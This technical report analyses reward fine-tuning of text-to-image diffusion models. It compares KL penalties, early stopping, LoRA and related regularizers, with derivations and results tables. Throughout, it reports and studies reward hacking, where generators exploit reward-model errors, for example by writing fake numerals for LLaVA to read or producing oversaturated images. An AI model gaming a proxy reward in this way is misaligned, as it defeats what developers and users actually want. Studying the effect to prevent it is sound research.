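# Early stopping, LoRA scaling and truncated backpropagation as implicit regularizers in diffusion reward fine-tuning

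## How a diffusion model is fine-tuned on a reward, and what goes wrong

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned images from the internet, so it learns to imitate those images, including the ugly and mislabelled ones. Reward fine-tuning is a shorter second stage of training that adjusts the model to raise the scores its pictures receive from a separate network. This network, called the reward model, is a stand-in for human judgement. The pictures improve at first, but later they tend to look alike or develop oversaturated colour and other unrequested features that score well.

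The standard defence is to discourage the model from moving away from the base model it started from, by adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Many methods leave this penalty out, and their users instead stop training early, train a small add-on to the weights and scale it down afterwards, or pass the reward signal back through only the last few steps of image generation. Diffusion-DPO has a comparison with the base model built into its loss. Whether such implicit controls can replace the penalty depends on which of two separate problems they have to prevent.

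### From noise to image

Sampling starts from $x_T$, an array of independent Gaussian noise, and ends at $x_0$, the image. In between, the sampler calls a single network over and over, often 50 times. This network is the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, $c$ for the prompt and $t$ for the step. In pretraining, the denoiser receives a clean image mixed with noise in known proportions, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ under a squared-error loss. Rearranging that mixture turns any noise prediction into a guess at the clean image:

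$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Early in the chain this guess is a blur, so the sampler does not stop there. It mixes noise back in at a slightly lower level and asks the denoiser again. The DDIM sampler reuses the noise it has just predicted:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

Nothing random happens after the draw of $x_T$, so each noise sample leads to exactly one image. A stochastic sampler instead draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance follows a fixed schedule. The same $x_T$ can then lead to many images, and every step has a probability that one can write down exactly. (Stable Diffusion, the model in most of the early experiments, runs the whole chain in a compressed latent space and decodes the result into pixels at the end.)

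### The scores

The LAION aesthetic predictor, the oldest of the common reward models, scores an image without using the prompt. It is a small model on top of CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared space. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner et al., 2023) reports that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10, and that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork.

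Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore are both versions of OpenCLIP-H, an open CLIP model, fine-tuned on people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. HPSv2's data comes from annotators who judged the output of a wide range of generators, while PickScore's comes from users of a web app who generated and rated their own pairs. ImageReward is also trained on human preferences. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that reward models of this kind reach at most 65–70% accuracy on held-out human judgements. Random guessing between two images would get 50%.

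More rewards have become available since then. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups current rewards into those that measure aesthetics and preference, those that measure how well the image matches the prompt (VQAScore, for example), and UnifiedReward, which covers both.

Whichever reward model $r$ one picks, the objective is the same:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(x_0(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

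Fine-tuning draws a prompt and some noise, generates an image, scores it, and adjusts the model to make the average score as high as possible. The formula contains no term that involves the base model or measures the variety of the images.

### Two ways to climb

Policy-gradient methods treat image generation as a series of decisions and need nothing from the reward model except its score. Black and colleagues call theirs denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). It uses a stochastic sampler, because the gradient requires the probability of each step:

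$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

The method makes the steps that led to a high-scoring image more probable and those that led to a low-scoring image less probable. In practice, it standardizes scores for each prompt, so an image counts as low-scoring if it falls below that prompt's average. The reward can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size, and also a score based on how LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described the image. The method needs a great many generated images because one number per image gives little information about what to change.

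The other family of methods differentiates the reward model, which is possible because most reward models are neural networks. The derivative of the score with respect to the pixels shows how to change the image to raise the score, and the chain rule extends this derivative back through the sampler to the denoiser's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) named their version DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They used the DDIM sampler but found that a stochastic sampler worked about as well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the LAION predictor as the reward, their methods raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

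DRaFT is closely related to ReFL and AlignProp. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for all three. ReFL scores the one-step guess $\hat{x}_0$ from a randomly chosen point in the chain and keeps the original pretraining term in its loss. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of steps. Memory is the obstacle for these methods, because 50 calls to a large network produce many intermediate results to store. In DRaFT, Clark and colleagues recomputed most of these results instead of storing them, trained only a LoRA adapter, and in some variants backpropagated through only the last few sampling steps.

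Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model's weights and adds a small trainable correction beside each matrix it adapts. Where a layer used to compute $W_0 x$, it now computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide, so that their product has the shape of $W_0$ but a low rank. Clark and colleagues set the inner dimension to 8 for small runs and 32 for large ones. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an inner dimension of 8 means 16,000 trainable numbers in place of a million. Because $W_0$ itself never changes, one can also shrink $BA$ after training and so weaken the fine-tuning.

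### Where the objective leads

Jena and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that if the optimizer worked perfectly and the model could represent any distribution over images, it would produce only one image for each prompt.

The reasoning is short. Expected reward is an average of scores, weighted by how often the model produces each image. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number only when all the weight sits there. So the best distribution for prompt $c$ is a point mass,

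$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \delta(x_0 - x^*_c), \qquad x^*_c = \arg\max_{x_0} r(x_0, c)$$

Jena and colleagues derive this with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ that enforces total probability 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r(x) = \beta$ for every $x$, which no ordinary reward satisfies. Because probabilities cannot be negative, the optimum instead has $p(x) = 0$ wherever $r(x) < \beta$, with $\beta$ equal to the highest available reward. If several images tie for that reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so the objective does not favor a varied mixture over a single image.

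The proof also explains why one attempt to restore variety failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the images collapsed even with 95% of it switched off. Jena and colleagues show that averaging a reward over this randomness produces another fixed reward, with its own single best image. Clark and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for differences between images in the same batch. The lemma does not cover this reward, which depends on more than one image. Adding the reward brought back some variety, but the aesthetic score was lower and the images were overly stylized.

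The lemma identifies the optimum, but not how quickly, or whether, a given training run reaches it. A real denoiser cannot represent every distribution, a low-rank adapter restricts it further, and training ends at some point. All the implicit controls rely on training stopping short of the optimum, but it can still end closer to the optimum than one might hope. In an example from Jena and colleagues, the larger model SDXL, trained on PickScore, generated an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from six different noise samples, and the images lost the base model's variation in pose and background. Their runs passed the gradient through only the last sampling step, and they report severe collapse even with LoRA adapters.

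(Jena and colleagues also list DPO among the algorithms their proof covers. That looks too broad, since DPO's loss compares the model with a reference and is not plain expected reward.)

The lemma applies to each prompt separately. If the reward depends on the prompt, the lemma does not imply that the best image of a cat resembles the best image of a teapot. The LAION predictor's reward does not depend on the prompt, so the same image is optimal for every prompt. But *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods using human-preference rewards also produce similar faces, styles, layouts and colour tones for varied prompts. The lemma alone cannot explain this if the reward depends on the prompt. The likelier cause is a fault in the reward model, which favours the same visual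 features whatever the prompt.

### Two failures with one name

Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. Jena and colleagues use it to describe a model that produces only a very small subset of images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* uses it for optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that makes results worse by the true standard. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) has a similar definition, in which scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. This report calls the loss of variety "diversity collapse" and uses "reward hacking" only for the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

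Black and colleagues report a case of reward exploitation in which they trained on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals and based the score on LLaVA's description of the picture. The diffusion model learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA's description relied on the text. In another run, they rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the model ended up producing pure high-frequency noise. The reward measured file size exactly, but file size was a poor proxy for whether a person would want to look at the image.

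The problem also occurs in newer models. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that during training on HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed into severe oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. The optimizer is partly responsible. GRPO, a policy-gradient method, generates a group of images and trains on how each score compares with the rest of its group. When the scores are nearly equal, standardizing them turns tiny differences into large training signals, and a reward model's quirks are most likely to outweigh real quality when the differences are tiny.

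Clark et al. and Jena et al. appear to disagree about what causes reward hacking. Clark et al. say that it "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and that an efficient optimizer is useful partly because it finds those deficiencies quickly. Jena et al. quote this view and reject it, arguing that the objective itself makes hacking unavoidable, whatever the reward.

A perfect reward model would score every image exactly as its human users would. Maximizing its score could never produce garish colours that the users dislike, or misspelled numbers over turtles, but it would still produce the single best astronaut on a unicorn for every noise sample. So Jena and colleagues are right about collapse, though their proof doesn't establish whether that image is any good. Clark and colleagues' diagnosis fits exploitation, which better reward models would reduce, but their example is a model collapsing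 onto one high-reward image, which a better reward would not have prevented.

Clark and colleagues could reply that people want variety, so a reward that ignores variety is deficient too. That is fair, but every reward model described above scores images one at a time, and no such reward can account for a preference about the whole set. Fixing this deficiency means changing the objective, which Jena and colleagues recommend anyway.

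### Measuring the damage

A rising training reward is compatible with both failures, so researchers need other measures, and each of those has a blind spot.

KL divergence is the most direct measure of drift, the distance between the fine-tuned model's output distribution and the base model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)}\right]$$

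KL divergence from the base model is large when the fine-tuned model often produces images that the base model would almost never produce. Nobody can compute it exactly for diffusion models, so papers report an upper bound, summed over the sampling steps, or a simplified form of that bound. More importantly, KL divergence does not distinguish improvements from defects, so better-drawn hands and lurid skies can increase it by the same amount.

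The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images through the features that an image classifier, Inception, extracts from them. It summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Papers often compute FID against real photographs, but Jena and colleagues compute it against the base model's output, which makes it another measure of drift. It doesn't distinguish a change of style from a loss of variety. They construct a misleading case in which a set of images that keeps its full variety but shifts in style gets a worse FID than a set that keeps its style but loses variety. They also generated only 2,000 images, 50 for each of 40 prompts, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for features with 2,048 dimensions.

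Recall against the base model is meant to measure variety more directly. To compute it, one draws a sphere in feature space around each of the fine-tuned model's images, reaching to its $k$-th nearest neighbour (Jena and colleagues use $k = 10$). Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. A collapsed model covers few of them and scores near zero. A model that has kept every pose and background and changed only the style may also score near zero, because its images have moved elsewhere in feature space. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance that compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, which measure how widely each set spreads regardless of where it lies. However, this distance counts useless variety as much as the variety the base model had.

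A held-out reward is a second reward model that is not used in training. If the training reward rises while the held-out reward falls, the model is probably exploiting a flaw in the training reward. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and used the LAION predictor as the held-out reward. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score fell within 25,000 scored images.

In Clark and colleagues' benchmark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 with the gradient cut to the last step raises the average to 0.3467, while training on PickScore instead raises it to 0.2875, less than a quarter of the gain. Exploitation does not explain the whole difference, because the two rewards reflect different preferences. The gain that does transfer may not be real improvement either, because HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned from the same network on the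 same kind of data, and a held-out reward cannot detect an error it shares with the training reward. A held-out reward also scores images one at a time, so it cannot detect a collapse in diversity.

The remaining option is to ask people, which comes closest to the true standard but is also the slowest and most expensive. Participants usually pick the better of two images, so a model that produces the same excellent image every time can win every comparison. Jena and colleagues instead showed their 36 participants nine images per method side by side, and asked about diversity separately from quality and agreement with the prompt. Few preference studies do this, so a high win rate alone is weak evidence that a model has kept its diversity.

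## The explicit KL penalty

An explicit KL penalty changes which model counts as the best one. For each prompt $c$, fine-tuning now maximizes

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

with a weight $\lambda > 0$ that the developer picks. (Many papers write $\beta$ for it.) The weight works as an exchange rate. KL divergence comes in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one more nat of drift has to bring in at least $\lambda$ of expected reward to be worth it. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is plain expected reward again, and its optimum is the single image per prompt from Jena and colleagues' lemma.

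### The tilted optimum

Both terms are averages over the model's own images, so they combine into one:

$$J_\lambda = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\,e^{r(x_0, c)/\lambda}}\right]$$

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all images. Dividing it by $Z_c = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_{\text{base}}}[e^{r(x_0,c)/\lambda}]$ turns it into a probability distribution,

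$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z_c}\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\,e^{r(x_0, c)/\lambda}$$

and the objective becomes $J_\lambda = \lambda \log Z_c - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. Training cannot change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the one optimum, and researchers call it the tilted distribution, because the reward tilts the base model's probabilities towards high scores.

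It is easier to see what the tilt does by comparing two images, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *GARDO*:

$$\frac{p^*(x^1)}{p^*(x^2)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x^1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x^2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x^1) - r(x^2)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Images with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the base model. If the reward model gives the same score to an astronaut riding left and an astronaut riding right, the ratio between them stays the same. So for any positive $\lambda$, diversity collapse is no longer optimal, although the optimum comes close to it when $\lambda$ is very small.

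The penalty still allows exploitation of the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an image by $\delta$, the image's odds against a correctly rated one are too high by a factor of $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an error of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks this factor, but it shrinks the gain from every real improvement in the same way, because the formula contains the reward model's scores but not which of them are wrong.

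A one-dimensional case has exact numbers. Let the base model be a standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$, and let the reward be $r(x) = x$. Then

$$p^*(x) \propto e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{x/\lambda} \propto e^{-(x - 1/\lambda)^2/2}$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $1/\lambda$ and variance 1. The KL divergence between two normals of variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, here $1/(2\lambda^2)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mean shifts by 2 and the KL is 2 nats. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.25 doubles the shift to 4 and quadruples the KL to 8. Without the penalty there is no optimum at all, since a larger mean always scores higher.

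The spread stays the same in this example only because the reward has no peak. With $r(x) = -(x-2)^2/2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance of $p^*$ falls to one third. Some variety is lost even with an exact penalty when the reward peaks at one point.

The tilted distribution also has the highest expected reward of any distribution at its level of drift. If another distribution had a higher reward at the same KL or less, it would also have a higher $J_\lambda$, and $p^*$ would not be the optimum. Sweeping $\lambda$ therefore traces the reward–drift frontier, the best reward available at each level of drift. No implicit control can exceed this frontier, and a real training run with an explicit penalty may fall below it too, because it has to approximate the KL and may not reach the optimum.

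### From final images to single steps

The KL between final images has no usable formula, because the probability of ending at a particular image is an integral over every chain of noisy intermediate images that leads there. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *DPOK*, an early policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, and replaced the quantity with an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big]$$

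The proof compares whole chains, from $x_T$ to $x_0$, instead of final images. The image is part of the chain, so two models cannot differ more in their images than in their chains. A chain's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting noise and each step, so its logarithm is a sum. The starting-noise term cancels when the two models are compared because both start from the same Gaussian noise.

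The gap between the two sides measures how much the models' denoising paths to the same image differ. A fine-tuned model that produced exactly the base model's images through different denoising paths would still incur a penalty.

Each term in the sum has a simple form. A stochastic sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, $s_t$, stays fixed in training, so the formula from the one-dimensional example applies again, now divided by the variance:

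$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2 s_t^2} = \frac{k_t^2}{2 s_t^2}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, c, t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the two means, and $k_t$ is a constant from the noise schedule that converts a difference in predicted noise into a difference in means. The penalty is therefore a weighted squared difference between the two denoisers' predictions for the same noisy image. It requires one extra call to the base model per step, which with a LoRA adapter means running the model with the adapter switched off.

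With deterministic DDIM, $s_t$ is zero. The slightest disagreement between the denoisers sends the two samplers to different points with certainty, and the right-hand side of the bound becomes infinite. The bound is still true but useless. Users of deterministic samplers instead keep the squared difference and give it a finite weight. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do so in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*: they generate images with a deterministic solver, add fresh noise, and penalize the squared difference with a weight of 1 at every noise level. (Their model predicts a velocity, which points from the image towards the noise, but one can convert it into a noise prediction.)

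That quantity is a reasonable measure of how much the denoiser has changed, but it does not bound the KL between the images. Suppose a deterministic sampler moved each output slightly towards the nearest point of a very fine grid. The squared differences could be tiny, yet the outputs could cluster so tightly that the KL from the base model became arbitrarily large. A real denoiser is unlikely to do this. Still, in papers that train with a deterministic sampler, "KL" usually refers to the squared difference rather than the KL between the images.

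### The penalty in DPOK and on a Swiss roll

DPOK also simplifies the gradient of the KL penalty. A change in the weights alters the denoiser's predictions on the noisy images it receives, and it also alters which noisy images it receives later in the chain. The exact gradient has a term for each effect. DPOK omits the second term to save computation, so it does not quite follow the gradient of its own objective, but Fan and colleagues found that the first term alone worked well.

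They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 through a LoRA adapter, with ImageReward as the reward. The reward had a weight of 10 and the penalty 0.01, so $\lambda = 0.001$. Even this small value can matter because the penalty sums squared differences over thousands of latent coordinates and every sampling step. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit", they trained with and without the penalty and averaged scores over 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty scored high on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which served as a held-out reward, while the model trained without it could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

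One prompt is weak evidence, but Fan and colleagues also trained on 104 prompts from the MS-COCO caption dataset with a penalty weight ten times smaller. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while the aesthetic score went from 5.39 to 5.43. Both changes are relative to the base model, so they do not show how much of a drop in the aesthetic score the penalty prevented.

Their experiments with supervised fine-tuning are more informative about why the penalty helps. In that method, the base model generates a fixed set of 20,000 images, and training gives more weight to those with high rewards. Penalizing distance from the base model's predictions reduced the oversaturation there too, but a penalty strong enough to do so clearly also lowered ImageReward a lot. Fan and colleagues suspect that the results differ because DPOK evaluates the penalty on fresh samples from the current model, including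 any strange new images the model has begun to produce, while the supervised version evaluates it only on the fixed set.

On a small enough problem, one can estimate the KL between final samples directly instead of using the bound. Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, used 300 points along a two-dimensional spiral, the "Swiss roll", with a reward of 1 for samples whose first coordinate lies between −5 and 6 and 0 for all others. They compared DDPO, which has no penalty, with DPOK and with their own method, which penalizes distance from the training data instead of from a pretrained model. DDPO over-optimized the reward, and its samples moved too far from the original data. DPOK did about as well as their method when the pretrained model was good.

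In this experiment, every distribution inside the strip earns the full reward of 1, whether or not it follows the spiral, so DDPO can leave the spiral without losing reward. The tilted optimum of the KL-penalized objective makes each point in the strip $e^{1/\lambda}$ times more likely relative to the points outside, but preserves the shape of the spiral within the strip.

DPOK fell well behind Gao and colleagues' method when the pretrained model fitted the data poorly, both on the spiral and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Penalizing distance from the pretrained model preserves that model's faults as well as its strengths.

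### When the sum over steps gives the right optimum

A small upper bound guarantees a small KL, but the model that best trades reward against the bound is generally not $p^*$. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) derives the condition under which it is.

The difficulty comes from the starting noise. Fine-tuning changes the steps of the chain but leaves the distribution of $x_T$ alone, so the model can shift probability only among the images it can reach from a given $x_T$. The optimum of the per-step objective is therefore

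$$p(x_T, x_0) = p_{\text{base}}(x_T, x_0)\,\frac{e^{r(x_0)/\lambda}}{Z(x_T)}, \qquad Z(x_T) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\lambda} \mid x_T\big]$$

with a separate normalizer for every noise sample. Averaging over $x_T$ gives back $p^*$ if $Z(x_T)$ is the same for all of them, and in most samplers it varies.

Suppose the base model produces images A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by $\lambda \log 3$. The tilted distribution then has A three times as often as B. But if each noise sample can lead to only one image, tilting the distribution for that sample changes nothing, and the optimum still produces A and B equally often. If every noise sample can lead to either image with equal probability, the optimum for each sample is three quarters A, matching the tilted distribution.

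The condition is that the base sampler's final image must be independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. It adds enough fresh noise early in the chain to erase $x_T$, and almost none near the end. The original stochastic diffusion sampler, DDPM, is memoryless in the limit of many small steps. DDIM is not, because $x_T$ completely determines $x_0$. Fine-tuning has to use the memoryless schedule, but users can sample from the finished model with any schedule, including a deterministic one.

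DPOK uses a DDPM chain, so it nearly meets the condition, apart from the missing part of the gradient. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' algorithm generates images with the memoryless sampler, takes the gradient of the reward at the finished image and carries it back through the base model to each earlier step. Least-squares regression then trains the fine-tuned network to differ from the base network by an amount proportional to that gradient. They report better scores on held-out reward models than earlier methods, with good diversity. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the regression to arbitrary noise schedules. Outside the memoryless case, though, the normalizers no longer cancel, so the method is no longer guaranteed to reach $p^*$.

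### What a fixed weight and a fixed anchor cost

A developer has to choose $\lambda$ before training, and testing each value takes a full run. Values do not carry over between papers, because rewards have different scales and some methods sum the per-step KL terms while others average them.

The base model can also be a poor reference point. The penalty pulls harder as the model moves away from it. In the one-dimensional example, the reward pushes the mean upwards with a constant slope of 1 while the penalty pulls it back with a slope of $\lambda$ times the distance travelled, so progress slows long before it stops at $1/\lambda$. The penalty also works against images that the base model rarely produces. If the base model produces one image a thousand times less often than another, the rarer image needs a reward advantage of about $6.9\lambda$ for the fine-tuned model to produce both equally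 often.

He and colleagues measured these drawbacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned with GRPO. The reward was GenEval, which automatically checks whether the number, colour and position of objects in an image are correct. The held-out rewards included HPSv3, a newer preference model. They measured diversity as the average distance between image features within a group. These were the results after 2,000 steps:

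| Run | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty prevented nearly all the damage, but the run gained only 0.18 on GenEval, compared with 0.31 without a penalty. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on ten, which the base model got right 1% of the time. Accuracy on ten objects was 28% without a penalty and 9% at $\lambda = 0.04$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it was still 27%, but accuracy on one to nine objects fell from 77% to 56%.

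These runs all had the same number of steps, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty lowers the maximum reward or only slows progress toward it. In the results that Zhu and colleagues tabulate, Flow-GRPO, the method He and colleagues built on, reached 0.95 on GenEval both with and without a penalty, and the penalized model had better held-out scores. The possibility that a KL penalty mostly slows training matters a great deal for early stopping.

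### Penalizing some samples more than others

GARDO is He and colleagues' attempt to keep the KL penalty's protection without slowing training. They argue that only images with misleading scores need a penalty. To find these images, they rank each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. They then penalize only the images that rank highest on the training reward relative to the other two, about 10% of the batch. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. A further term strengthens the training signal for good images that look unlike the rest of their group.

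GARDO matched the unpenalized run on GenEval and scored much higher than it on HPSv3, though still below both the base model and the run with the ordinary KL penalty. He et al. also list the LAION predictor and ImageReward among their unseen metrics, but results on these two need some care. Unlike HPSv3 and PickScore, they influence training, because they decide which images receive the penalty.

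The version without the diversity term also had less variety than the base model. This is expected if the selective penalty mainly counters reward exploitation. The penalty doesn't apply to most images, so an optimizer can narrow the model towards a few images that are good without exploiting the reward, and never trigger it.

Replacing the reference has a cost that the KL readings can hide. Suppose training reaches the tilted optimum, the reference moves there, and training starts again with the same $\lambda$. After $n$ rounds the model is

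$$p_n(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\lambda}$$

which is the optimum for a weight of $\lambda/n$. In the one-dimensional example with $\lambda = 0.5$, four rounds move the mean to 8, at a KL of 32 nats from the original model, while the KL from the latest reference never exceeds 2. GARDO does not run each round to its optimum or penalize every image, so the formula exaggerates its drift. But its limit applies to each round and not to the total. In a separate test with legible text as the reward, HPSv3 slipped from 9.75 to 9.51 between step 600 and step 1,400, and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

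Zhu and colleagues call this effect accumulated tilting and keep a fixed anchor because of it. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation, starts from the logarithm of the tilted optimum:

$$r(x, c) = \lambda \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \lambda \log Z_c$$

The equation would be a good training target, but it contains $Z_c$, which can't be computed. Because $Z_c$ is the same for all images from one prompt, subtracting the group's average from both sides removes it. The model learns to match the remaining differences, using a comparison of denoising errors in place of the log-ratio. The reference in this equation moves slowly during training. When Zhu and colleagues let it move fast, the KL from the pretrained model became large and erratic, and a run that rewarded legible text ended up producing plain words on flat backgrounds.

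They therefore add a second penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained model, and multiply its weight by the image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Low-scoring images can change quickly, while images that already score well stay close to what the pretrained model would produce, because further gains in their reward are more likely to come from the reward model's flaws. The penalty uses the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt and usually gives better images than the model produces without it.

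On the same base model, their method raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.93 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44. With legible text as the reward, it reached an accuracy of 0.92 and an ImageReward score of 0.87. DiffusionNFT, a related method without the fixed anchor, reached an accuracy of 0.97 but an ImageReward score of −0.81. In their ablation, which used smaller groups of images than the main runs, the adaptive weight sped up training with little loss of quality. They did not measure variety in their main comparison.

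Unlike GARDO's test for suspect images, this rule does not distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones, so a correct picture of ten objects gets the full penalty. The developer must also still choose a weight. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for text, 0.08 for GenEval and 0.01 for a mixture of rewards.

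## Stopping training early

A developer who uses a KL penalty sets its strength before training. With early stopping, the developer trains on the reward alone, saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, and afterwards picks one from before the images deteriorated. All the candidates come from one run, and training past the best checkpoint wastes only computing time. The method assumes that training makes the improvements people want before it raises the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

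### Why a short run stays close to the base model

Training starts at the base model and moves a limited distance per step, so a short run cannot go far. A quadratic objective shows which changes it makes first. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights, and suppose that the expected reward peaks at $\theta^*$ and falls off as a parabola in each direction $i$:

$$J(\theta) = J(\theta^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

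The curvature $h_i$ measures how steeply the reward falls away from the peak. Gradient flow is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps. It moves each weight at a speed of $h_i(\theta^*_i - \theta_i)$, in proportion to what is left of the gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially. After a training time $\tau$ (the letter $t$ already stands for the sampling step), the run has closed this fraction of it:

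$$1 - e^{-h_i \tau}$$

Now suppose that training runs all the way to the optimum, but with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$. At the optimum the two forces balance, $h_i(\theta^*_i - \theta_i) = \lambda(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})$, and the fraction closed is

$$\frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}$$

Both fractions are near 0 in flat directions and near 1 in steep ones. When $h_i$ is very small they come to about $h_i\tau$ and $h_i/\lambda$, so a training time of $\tau$ does the work of a penalty weight of $1/\tau$. With $\lambda = 1/\tau$, the fractions compare as follows:

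| $h_i\tau$ | Stopped run | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

The two never differ by more than about 0.20. Stopping separates steep from flat directions more sharply, and one can see why by solving for the penalty weight that would reproduce the stopped run exactly:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{h_i}{e^{h_i\tau} - 1}$$

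This weight is close to $1/\tau$ in flat directions and almost zero in steep ones, so stopping early limits change only in the directions where training is slow.

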